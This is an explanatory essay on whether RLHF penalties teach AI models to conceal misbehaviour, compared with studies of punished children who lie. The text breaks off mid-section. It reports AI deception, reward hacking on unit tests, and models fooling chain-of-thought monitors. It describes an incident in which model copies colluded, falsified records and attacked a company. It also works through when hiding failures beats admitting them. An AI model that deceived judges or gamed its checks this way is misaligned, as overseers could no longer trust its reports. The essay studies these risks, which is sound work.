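# Punished children who learn to lie, and whether RLHF teaches AI models to deceive

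## The claim and who makes it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Some writers on AI compare this to punishing a child. If parents punish the misbehaviour they can see, the child may learn to hide it instead of stopping, and the worry is that a model trained with penalties will learn to hide its misbehaviour too. Others find the comparison reassuring, since many children who are told off grow up honest.

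### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the problem in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded for its podcast in late March 2023. If someone asks such a model why the sky is blue, it may reply with more questions, such as why it rains or why night is dark, because questions on the internet often come in lists. So developers train it further, often by having it imitate answers that human contractors wrote, and then with RLHF.

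In rough outline, a round of RLHF begins with the model producing different answers to the same prompt, drawn partly at random. People read a small fraction of the answers and say which are good. The developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a piece of text and returns a number estimating how highly people would judge it. The reward model can then score every answer, including those nobody read. An algorithm makes small changes to the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that answers like the high scorers become more likely and answers like the low scorers become less likely. The process repeats many times, changing the model's policy, meaning the way it behaves across situations.

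A penalty here is just a low or negative score. It makes the scored behaviour less likely, and it implies nothing about suffering.

The most important detail for the comparison with children is that the person or reward model scoring an answer sees only its text and can't directly observe how the AI model arrived at it. In an example from Cotra, developers score a model on the quality of its code and on how little it spent on the experiments behind it. A model that secretly charges some of its computing time to another team's budget can run better experiments and produce better code. If nobody notices, it gets a higher score than a model that kept to the budget. The developers have then unintentionally rewarded deception, in the sense of causing a false belief in someone in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth.

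### Three claims that travel together

People usually state the comparison as a single thought, but it contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- Penalties fail to stop misbehaviour. The learner carries on much as before.
- Penalties teach concealment: the misbehaviour continues, and the learner hides it from whoever does the judging.
- Penalties produce a general disposition to deceive, which turns up in situations far from the ones where the penalties fell.

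If a child keeps taking biscuits in full view of the parents, punishment has failed, but the child isn't concealing anything. A child who takes them only when the parents are out has learned concealment about biscuits, but may still be truthful about homework. The alarming claim is that punishment teaches a general disposition to deceive, and that claim needs the most evidence. Such evidence is hard to interpret because the judge sees less misbehaviour both when a penalty works and when it teaches concealment.

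### Cotra's two outcomes

In her interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra set out both readings of the punished child without claiming to know which was right. Wiblin asked whether fairly mild discouragement of deception during training might be enough to steer a model towards honesty.

Cotra replied that some people think there is a lot of slack. They picture training as something like raising a kid, since the model starts out weaker than the people shaping it. Sometimes the kid eats a bunch of candy unnoticed and benefits from going behind the parents' backs, but mostly the parents notice. The kid learns a crude rule that sneaking doesn't work, or perhaps comes to think honesty is good in itself, and this persists into adulthood, when sneaking would be easy. A model might likewise stay honest, as a "vestige of its history", even after it became far more capable than the people judging it.

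Other people think judges' mistakes are enough for RLHF to teach deception. If judges wrongly reward deception even once in 10,000 times, a policy that exploits those mistakes scores higher than one that doesn't. It is hard to see how judges could keep their error rate below that when the model understands the domain better than they do.

Cotra called this one of the things she worried about most. If developers could stop deception by penalising the acts they caught and similar ones, they could fix problems as they came up. She feared that the penalised model instead "just becomes more patient and more careful". In either case, the developers would stop seeing the behaviour.

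This seemed perverse to Wiblin, since reinforcement generally moves a learner towards what the trainer wants, and he asked why deception should be an exception. Cotra answered that it isn't, and gave a coding example. Developers often check code with unit tests, which feed a program an input and compare its output with the right one. Suppose that on Wednesday a model is asked for a working program, gets hold of the tests and writes code that handles only those cases. It earns a high score. On Thursday the developers discover that the program doesn't work and penalise the trick. On Friday the model probably writes the code properly. Cotra agreed that reinforcement had worked as usual here, but she wanted to know which change inside the model produced Friday's behaviour. Training might have weakened a tendency to deceive, or it might have left that tendency alone and lengthened the time horizon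 over which the model plans.

Cotra leaned further towards the gloomier answer because judges miss some deceptions. Suppose the model also doctored some financial logs to make its earnings look better, and nobody noticed because this was subtler than its trick with the tests. The model is then penalised for the trick but still rewarded for the doctored logs. Wiblin suggested a rule of thumb that a model learns honesty if the judges catch more than half of its deceptions. Cotra thought this too crude, and she seems right. The rule would make sense if the judges caught a random sample, but they catch the deceptions that are easy to catch, so the model can learn from the scores which deceptions are safe. She guessed that the model would end up with a messy mixture of some general aversion to deception and a preference for the kinds that had gone unpunished.

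That guess falls between the two pictures of the child, and Cotra offered it only as a guess. She said there was little empirical work on the question and sketched a possible experiment. Researchers would train a model that starts out weaker than its judges and later overtakes them. They would vary how many deceptions the judges miss, from none to one in 10,000 to one in a hundred, and see whether the model stays honest once it could get away with lying.

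Her own analogy for AI training makes the child the judge. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, based on interviews and work trials. A candidate who honestly reports a bad quarter can look worse to him than one who covers it up. This analogy may fit better for models that know more than the people scoring them, but it lacks what made the candy story hopeful, which is that parents usually notice the lie.

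### The argument without the child

Steven Byrnes (2025, revised January 2026) reaches the pessimistic conclusion without the comparison to punished children in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI that would learn roughly the way the brain does. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the system's actions and the state of the world, which an outside observer could see. RLHF qualifies because the reward model scores only the output text. Byrnes argues that under such a reward, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

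A learner has to break rules sometimes to find out that doing so is penalised, and no judge catches every breach. Following the rules therefore earns the better score most of the time, while following them except when you can get away with breaking them earns it every time. Given enough training, Byrnes expects the learner to settle on the rule with the exception. To the objection that a plain rule is simpler, and so easier to learn, he replies that game-playing programs already handle exceptions of this sort, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

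Byrnes also considers whether developers could use honeypots, staged temptations that they secretly watch, to penalise a model for taking the bait until it no longer wanted to. He answers with the analogy of a prisoner who tries to escape a few times and is caught and harshly punished. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect him to wait for the police. Punishment taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave.

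The prisoner is a vivid example, but he wanted his freedom before anyone punished him. The child with the candy is still forming, and optimists hope that early correction will shape what the child wants. Byrnes answers that undetected rule-breaking earns reward during training and so creates the desire in the first place. The strength of that answer depends on how often rule-breaking goes undetected and whether the learner can tell in advance when it will. Byrnes also says that his basic argument isn't airtight, because training does not reliably find the highest-scoring policy.

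Byrnes also exempts present-day RLHF from his strongest conclusion, that the AI will secretly look for chances to do something catastrophic. He thinks RLHF adds little to what a model can do, and that developers limit how much it changes the weights. He also thinks it encourages long schemes less because it mostly rewards short tasks. He is more worried about training that bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, and he notes that models with a lot of that training have often lied and cheated.

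### Parents, a therapist and a captive in Hell

The best-known statement of the comparison, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), concerns something narrower than RLHF. Mowshowitz was discussing an OpenAI experiment on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had a second model check that text for signs of cheating and made its verdicts part of the first model's score. A little of this training improved the model, but after a lot of it the model still cheated and hid this behind innocent-looking reasoning. "Anyone with a child, or who was a child, will recognize it," Mowshowitz wrote. His explanation was that a learner can satisfy the monitor by not cheating or by fooling it, and not cheating is easier to stumble on. Under light pressure the learner therefore stops cheating, but under heavy pressure it eventually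 learns to fool the monitor.

Mowshowitz's claim is conditional and concerns concealment. He proposed scoring only the final output and leaving the reasoning alone, which is what ordinary RLHF does. A reader can therefore accept everything he says about children and monitors and still think RLHF is a reasonable way to train a model.

People also make the comparison more bluntly online, saying that children who are punished for lying just get better at it. Some of them propose looking for an AI equivalent of what psychologists study in self-determination theory, the conditions under which people adopt values as their own without a reward for each act that expresses them. One idea is to train models on games in which a lie helps at first but ruins the liar later.

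The psychologist Steven Hayes makes a related argument in *Moral Education of AI*, an essay that draws on a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. He argues that making AI moral may take the same work as raising moral humans, and that training should not rely on "shame, threat, or deception". But he does not mainly blame punishment for lying. He writes that children start to lie once they can take another person's perspective and discover that deception benefits them in the short term, and that they learn more from what adults model and reward than from what adults preach. He criticizes AI companies for rewarding flattery and small dishonesties. The Anthropic researchers found internal patterns that work somewhat like emotions, and in tests a model became more likely to deceive and blackmail when its "desperate" pattern was active. Hayes takes this as support for gentler training, but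 the finding is about the situation a model faces when it acts, and it does not show that a low score during training puts a model in any such state.

Scott Alexander used an adult rather than a child in his analogy, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in the summer of 2026. He was responding to *AI Alignment is the Default*, in which the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compared making AI safe to aviation safety, where engineers fix one problem after another without a grand theory of crashes. Alexander imagines Decker enslaved in Hell by slow-witted demons who beat him for mistakes and beat him harder for trying to escape. After a while he stops trying. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. When he asks whether the copies might revolt, an old demon clubs him and says this has trained him not to want to.

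Alexander then asks what a child learns from being punished for stealing cookies. The child might come to fear the parents or cookies, learn how not to get caught, or learn that there are rules, which most children eventually adopt as their own. He thinks that, so far as the comparison holds, penalties on AI probably work in all of these ways at once. He leans towards concealment because the rest of the training rewards models for success on tests, including some impossible ones, and penalises them when someone catches them cheating. In a footnote he says that the beatings stand for negative reinforcement and that he is making no claim about pain.

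Alexander's evidence is an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 copies of OpenAI models, set to work separately on a hacking test, found a way to communicate and cheat together. The evaluation organisation METR found 96 that had falsified their own records, and several hundred joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in search of the test's scoring code. The models had already been trained to be honest, so the incident is strong evidence that such training can fail and that models will hide cheating from a scorer. It is weaker evidence that penalties taught them to hide it, because nobody compared them with models trained without the penalties. Alexander also mentions that the agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer but took few steps to hide from humans, which fits poorly with the comparison to a sly child. He also cites research suggesting that bad habits from this kind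 of training don't immediately spread to other settings, which counts against a general disposition to deceive.

Decker's position had changed little by November, when he posted *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). He accepts that an AI might evade the systems monitoring it and do great damage, and he wants companies to spend more on monitoring and to delay when a situation looks risky. He also concedes that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming. But he argues that a child learning to talk can't prove it has understood its parents either, and people still communicate well enough. The comparison is flawed because using a misunderstood word tends to expose the mistake, while a policy that has learned concealment has learned to hide it.

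Although children feature in these arguments, none of the writers cites a study of punished children. Mowshowitz appeals to his readers' memories, and Alexander to kinds of children that everyone supposedly knows. Cotra was reporting other people's intuitions. Even Hayes, who has decades of research on behaviour change to draw on, tells readers to ask any parent if they doubt that moralising fails. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee published a fairly direct test in 2011, comparing lying among pupils at a punitive school and a non-punitive one.

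## What studies of punished children found

Talwar and Lee's study used the peeking test, a game that gives a child something small to lie about. Psychologists call it the temptation resistance paradigm, and much of what they know about children's lies comes from it.

### The peeking test

A child sits facing away from a table and has to name a toy, without turning round, from a sound that an adult plays. The first sounds are easy, such as "I love cookies" for Cookie Monster in the version that UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes. The adult then plays a sound that gives no clue to the toy, such as Beethoven's "Für Elise", tells the child not to peek, and leaves the room for a minute or so while a hidden camera records the child.

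Most children look. Victoria Talwar, a psychologist at McGill University, told the *McGill Reporter* that 82% of the children in one of her studies looked within ten seconds. The adult then comes back and asks whether the child peeked. The camera has recorded what the child did, so the researchers know whether a "no" is a lie.

The adult then asks what the toy is. A child who didn't look can't know, so a child who denies peeking and then names the toy reveals the lie. In Talwar's example, a child says they didn't look, then says the toy is a red doggie and, when asked why, says they saw it. To keep up the lie, the child has to pretend not to know or guess wrong on purpose, which psychologists call semantic leakage control.

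Only children who peek can lie about peeking, so researchers report lying as a share of the peekers. If one group peeks more than another, the peekers in the two groups may already be different sorts of children. The adult in the test is also usually a stranger. Williams (2010) found in *Children's antisocial and prosocial lies to familiar and unfamiliar adults* that children were more likely to lie to an unfamiliar adult than to a parent, so the test may overstate how much they lie at home.

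### How lying develops

Most very young children who peek don't lie about it. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier work in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* and put the share of peekers who lie at 20–30% among two-year-olds, 50–60% among four-year-olds and more than 80% after the age of five. Three-year-olds fall between the two- and four-year-olds. In a 1989 study that Williams describes, 38% of the three-year-olds who peeked lied about it, another 38% confessed and the rest gave no verbal answer.

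A toddler's confession isn't always true, though. When Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested 252 Polish children aged two and a half, 27% of those who peeked lied about it, but 40% of those who hadn't peeked said they had. Some toddlers may simply say yes to adults. A toddler's "no" is just as hard to interpret, because children under four mostly can't yet reason about other people's false beliefs. Psychologists were already writing in 1909 about "pseudo-lies", false statements that come from a mistake or a wish rather than an intention to deceive.

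Children start lying before they can do it convincingly. In a 2002 study by Talwar and Lee, 16% of three-year-olds answered follow-up questions without giving themselves away, compared with 60% of seven-year-olds. Lying can also become less common as children get older. *Truthful but Misleading*, a 2020 study of Chinese children, cites earlier research in which 11- to 16-year-olds lied less than 8- to 10-year-olds, although each group had only 30 or 40 children.

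Talwar regards a child's first lie as a normal by-product of learning that other people have different beliefs and that the child can change them. Nearly every child has been told off for something, so none of this shows what a child who had never been punished would do. But most children start lying at roughly the same age without harsh punishment, so lying alone isn't evidence of a harsh upbringing. To link punishment to lying, a study has to show that punished children lie more, or more skillfully, than others their age.

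### Two schools in West Africa

Talwar and Lee tested 84 three- and four-year-olds from two private schools in the same neighbourhood that had very different discipline. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers at the first school routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them in front of the others for things like disrupting a class or forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the second school used time-outs or scolding, and sent children to the principal's office for serious offences.

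*Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* (2018), a popular article from the website Parenting Science, adds that the first school logged about 40 punishments a day. A child there could also be hit for getting a maths problem wrong. The two groups of pupils scored similarly on cognitive tests.

An experimenter who had grown up locally ran the peeking test with each child, without threats or speeches about honesty. Most children at both schools peeked, at about the same rate. According to Carol Church's summary for the University of Florida, 94% of the peekers at the punitive school lied about it, compared with 54% at the other school. The Parenting Science article gives the second figure as 55%, apparently because of rounding. On the follow-up question, almost 70% of the children from the punitive school claimed not to know what the toy was or deliberately guessed wrong, while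 17% of the others did.

The punitive school seems to have been the unusual one. Its lying rate of 94% would be high even for children over five, while the other school's 54% is about what researchers find among four-year-olds elsewhere. Talwar and Lee also noted that the liars at the punitive school were as convincing as six- and seven-year-olds in earlier studies.

### How much the comparison can show

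A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even with only 84 children. The bigger problem is that the study compared only one school with each kind of discipline, so any other difference between the schools could have contributed to the gap. Parents presumably chose these schools, and those comfortable with one that beats children may also hit their own at home or insist more on obedience. Both groups came from the same neighbourhood and had similar test scores, which removes some obvious differences but not differences in parenting.

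Even if the school was responsible, it isn't clear which part of it mattered. The pupils watched other children being hit, day after day. They could be hit for an honest mistake, so admitting anything may have seemed dangerous. They may also have learned tricks from each other. The gentler school punished children too, so the study compares harsh, frequent physical punishment with mild punishment and doesn't show what happens without any.

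I would put more weight on the follow-up question than on the lies themselves, if the doubts about "pseudo-lies" are right.

A three-year-old who says "no" may not mean to deceive anyone, but one who then guesses wrong on purpose surely does. Saying "I don't know" is more ambiguous, because a frightened child may avoid answering an adult without meaning to deceive.

Lee went further than the study's design allows when he said in the University of Toronto release that corporal punishment "actually improves their lying skills". The children told one kind of lie, in one game, to one adult. That is decent evidence that children in a harsh school conceal more, but only weak evidence that they had become more deceptive in general, since they might have been truthful with a grandmother who never hit them.

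Harsh discipline had no visible effect on whether children kept the rule against peeking once the adult had left the room. This is weak evidence that harsh discipline fails in general, because the temptation is so strong that most children give in whatever their school is like, and nobody had beaten them for peeking at toys. But *Harsh Physical Discipline and Externalizing Behaviors in Children*, a systematic review from 2022, cites several studies that link corporal punishment to more disruptive behaviour in class. Some of that link may exist because disruptive children provoke more punishment.

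The equal peeking rates make the comparison of lying more trustworthy. If the punitive school had scared its timid pupils out of peeking, only the bold ones would have had anything to lie about, and the difference in lying might have reflected their boldness.

### Better liars with weaker self-control

Talwar and Lee were surprised that the punitive school's pupils lied so well, because children from punitive environments tend to lag in cognitive development. A companion study, *Effects of a punitive environment on children's executive functioning*, makes their skill harder to explain. In it, Talwar, Stephanie Carlson and Lee compared 63 children aged three to six from two West African private schools, only one of which used corporal punishment. Executive functioning covers planning, abstract thinking and the ability to put off a reward. The children at the school with corporal punishment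 did significantly worse on these tasks, according to McGill University's *Spare the rod and develop the child* (2011). The researchers accounted for the children's vocabulary and their parents' beliefs about discipline, which makes differences between the families a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

Cuartas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries, according to *Cumulative Exposure to Harsh Discipline at Home and School on Child Development*. Physical punishment was associated with weaker executive functioning, with a fairly small difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

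A meta-analysis that Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite found only a small relationship between executive functioning and lying, and it was weaker for the first denial than for keeping the lie going. Weaker self-control is therefore compatible with more denials. The punished children's convincing follow-up answers still need explaining. Keeping up a lie seems to need self-control, because the child has to hold back the name of a toy they have just seen, so one would expect the punished children to be worse at it.

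Lee suggested that children in a harsh school try harder to lie well because more depends on the lie. Talwar told Trum more bluntly that a child might as well lie to avoid being hit, "but you'd better be good at it". Practice could also matter. In a 2018 experiment by Ding and colleagues, young children played a game that they could win only by deceiving someone. Within ten sessions many had worked out how, and they had also become better at understanding other people's minds. A child who has something to hide every day at school might get similar practice, though neither study of the schools tested this.

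### Threatening children at random

Researchers can assign children to hear a threat of punishment, though not to attend a school that beats them. Talwar, Arruda and Yachison (2015) gave the peeking test to 372 children aged four to eight in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior*. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work*, 251 children (67.5%) peeked, and 167 of those (66.5%) lied. Older children were slightly less likely to peek, but more likely to lie and better at maintaining the lie.

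The adult came back into the room and told half the children that they would be in trouble if they had peeked. The other half heard that the adult would not be cross. Some children in each half then heard that telling the truth would please the adult. Others heard that it was the right thing to do and that they would feel good about themselves, and the rest heard no appeal. The Parenting Science article gives these approximate lying rates among the peekers:

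| Appeal to honesty | Threatened with trouble | Told the adult would not be cross |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Truth is the right thing to do | 86% | 45% |
| Truth would please the adult | 61% | 35% |

The top row doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of punishment explains children's lies. With no appeal to honesty, children who were threatened with punishment lied no more readily than children who were told they wouldn't be punished. Perhaps the second group didn't believe a stranger's promise, or had some other reason to lie, such as embarrassment. Lying was also so common that a threat had little room to increase it.

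Telling children that honesty was right roughly halved lying when they didn't expect to be punished, but had no effect when they did. Telling them that the truth would please the adult still reduced lying under threat of punishment. Each figure is based on only about 40 children, so the smaller differences may not mean much, but the effect of the threat on the moral appeal was large and statistically significant.

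McGill's headline about punishing children for lying doesn't match the experiment. The adult threatened trouble for peeking, not for lying about it, and no child was punished. The threat also came after the children had peeked, so the experiment can't show whether it would have deterred them from peeking. It shows how children decide in the moment whether to confess, not how years of punishment might affect their character.

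The results fit advice from Angela Evans, a psychologist at Brock University. In the university's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children’s lying* (2024), she suggests giving a child who confesses a lighter punishment, such as one week without screens instead of two, and telling the child that it is lighter because they were honest. The child is still punished for the misbehaviour but has a reason to confess.

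### Stories, promises and adults who lie

Other experiments have reduced children's lying without changing how they are punished. Talwar told Trum that children who promise to tell the truth are half as likely to lie. Evans's group had children look in a mirror, point to parts of their face and say their name, which reduced lying most among three- and four-year-olds.

Some moral stories can also encourage honesty. In a 2014 experiment by Lee, Talwar and colleagues, children lied less after hearing about the young George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting what he did to the cherry tree. Talwar has found such stories more effective than ones like "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which the liar suffers for lying. This suggests that children may learn more from seeing honesty rewarded than from seeing lies punished, but the conclusion is tentative. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty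 in Chinese Young Children*, published in 2025, called the evidence on moral stories "limited and controversial".

Adults can also make children less honest by lying to them. For *Follow the liar* (2014), Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested 186 children aged three to seven. They told about half that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then admitted this was a trick to get them to come and play. Among the five- to seven-year-olds who had not been tricked, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of the peekers lied. Among those who had been tricked, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers lied. The share who both peeked and lied was therefore roughly twice as high among the tricked children, at about 70% compared with just over a third.

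One small lie from a stranger thus increased older children's lying by about as much as the gap between the two West African schools, though no one had threatened or punished the children. Hays and Carver don't know why, but the children may have copied the adult or felt that they owed no honesty to a liar. Three- and four-year-olds behaved the same whether or not the adult had lied to them. The West African pupils were that age, so dishonest teachers probably don't explain why pupils at the punitive school lied more.

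### Parents

Most punishment happens at home, where the evidence is messier. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, describe earlier findings on parenting and children's cheating and lying as inconsistent. Students with harsh parents cheated more in some studies, while a study of preschoolers found no connection between cheating and parenting. The studies measured parenting differently, which may partly explain the inconsistency. One study of students asked them what their parents were like, while the preschool study asked the parents.

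Several studies link controlling parents to more self-serving lies, and a review of 13 studies linked lying to cold relationships and poor communication. But Stouthamer-Loeber and Loeber found more deception among children whose parents supervised and disciplined them too little. Lying may be associated with both too much control and too little, in which case punishing less would not always help.

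Prodan and colleagues ran their own test with 196 Romanian children aged nine to eleven, using a trivia quiz in place of the toy. Children with rejecting parents were more likely to lie. But rejection isn't the same as punishment, and frequent lying may also lead parents to reject a child. According to research that Prodan and colleagues cite, poorer parents tend to be more controlling and punitive, yet children from better-off families in their sample deceived more. This fits poorly with the idea that harsh discipline is the main cause of lying.

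## When a training penalty favours concealment

A penalty can stop misbehaviour or lead the model to hide it, depending partly on how much reward the alternatives earn. Hiding a failure may earn a higher reward than admitting it, and the size of the difference depends on how often the judge notices the hidden failure.

### A break-even detection rate

Here is an illustration with made-up scores. A model has failed at a task and can either admit this or conceal it. Concealment scores 1 if the judge misses it and −P if the judge catches it, while admitting the failure scores h. If the judge catches a share d of concealments (the detection rate), concealment scores on average

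(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−P) = 1 − d(1 + P).

This is more than h whenever

d < (1 − h) / (1 + P).

| Score for admitting failure (h) | Penalty for caught concealment (P) | Concealment scores higher if the detection rate is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20% |
| −1 | 1 | 100% |

Tripling the penalty halves the detection rate the judge needs, and so does raising the score for an admission from 0.2 to 0.6. A heavier penalty for concealment therefore makes concealment less attractive, which contradicts the simplest version of the comparison with children. Penalising admissions causes the problem. If admitting a failure is penalised as heavily as getting caught hiding it (h = −1 and P = 1), the model loses nothing by trying to hide it, and concealment is the better choice unless detection is certain. Pupils faced something like these terms at the West African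 school where teachers hit children for honest mistakes.

Developers may set a low h without meaning to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do. A guess needn't be deceptive, but the same scoring would also favour a model that hides its ignorance on purpose.

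The formula treats every concealment as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the judge catches 90% of clumsy concealments and 10% of subtle ones, and that half of the model's failures allow a subtle concealment. Overall the judge would catch 50%, above the 40% in the first row of the table. But a policy that admits the failures it could hide only clumsily and conceals the rest scores 0.5 on average, compared with 0.2 for always admitting and 0 for always concealing. Catching more than half of the deceptions isn't enough here, as Cotra suspected.

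The reasoning above ranks policies by score but doesn't show which one training will produce, as Byrnes concedes of his own argument. Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries, so a model that never tries concealment is never rewarded for it.

### Dirt under the couch

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what the highest-scoring policy looks like when judges see only part of what an AI system does. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained the idea with an example from his childhood. His parents wanted him to clean the house, and he wanted to go out and play. He could sweep the dirt under the couch so that the house looked cleaner than it was. He could also carry the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working, which made a good impression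 even though the detour slowed the cleaning and got in the way of the television.

The paper's names for these are deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, Lang and colleagues compare the true value of what a policy does with its apparent value, meaning the value a judge would estimate from the visible part. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is an overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is an underestimation error. They average each error over everything the policy might do, then compare the policy with the truly best one:

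- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than the best policy and also a higher apparent value.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true value.

Their theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that the judge tends to prefer whatever looks better, with a probability set by how much better it looks. It also assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons from this judge and train as if the judge had seen everything. RLHF then favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

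A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

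In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on a graphics card. The judge reads only the log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, while going on to CUDA is worth 11 in total if it works and −4 if it visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same short log as stopping early. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, slightly worse than a visible one.

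Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees the short log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. The short log then looks worth −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The two ways of trying to install CUDA compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log errors openly | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Suppress errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

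RLHF therefore favours suppressing the errors, although the judge would be better off with the open log.

The agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the judge's suspicion of a short log exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is how much worse a hidden failure is than a visible one. With r = 1, the judge has to be about 83% sure that a short log hides a failure, and with r = 5, 50% sure. This is the earlier formula with h = −4 and P = 4 + r, but with suspicion in place of detection, because the judge marks down every short log without ever catching a particular lie. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the agent switched to open logging exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

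More suspicion isn't always better, though. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the judge is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge values the short log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail over a sensible decision that looks suspicious, which is called overjustification.

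Developers could try to correct for what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases, assuming they knew exactly how the judge formed beliefs. They got the best policy in three, once by luck. The correction failed in the case with even odds and 50% suspicion, because the judge's choices didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors.

The definition of deceptive inflation does not require intent. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately left out the agent's mental processes, so a policy that hits on a misleading behaviour by trial and error counts as deceptive even if it has no model of the judge's beliefs. Filan pointed out that this makes deception depend on how badly the judge reasons. In response, Emmons gave the example of a person who sees a robot innocently open a refrigerator and concludes that it has cleaned the whole house.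 He said RLHF would not favour opening refrigerators unless it earned the robot more approval.

The boy with the broom knew what his parents would think, but the theorem does not require an AI model to have that kind of understanding. It supports the claim that RLHF can favour concealment, but gives no reason to expect a general disposition to deceive.

### Persuasive wrong answers

For a while, the best-known experimental evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to spend up to three minutes judging each answer, and ten students to spend up to ten minutes judging each program.

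RLHF raised the judges' approval rate for the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward model, but barely improved the work's accuracy. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. With one built from general human preferences, they accepted 46.7% before and 70.2% afterwards. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

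Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found a more mundane explanation, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable, and the reward model didn't receive the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

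Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems fragile, and the missing text may not fully explain it.

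Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen's group defended the limited information as realistic, since people often can't check a long source. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the judges see, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to read the passage. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. But they reject the 2024 experiment as a measure of how strong the effect is in standard RLHF.

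Other results are consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the language model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF and counted explicitly positive claims that the model had no basis for making. After RLHF, the model made such claims in 84.5% of cases where it had no information, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where its information was negative, up from 11.8%. These increases are large, but, like the 2024 study, the comparison concerns a reward for sounding good and does not isolate the effect of penalising deception.

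### Training with a lie detector

A closer test of the comparison needs a judge that penalises lies but misses some of them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built one using a lie detector, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to flag outputs that the model represents as false. Their dataset had about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app. The background information includes a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

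Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the data and simulated judges for the rest. By design, the judges preferred an undetected lie to the truth. They gave 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer, and −1 to a lie the detector caught. The researchers used these scores to produce preferences between answers, then trained models, mainly versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, on those preferences.

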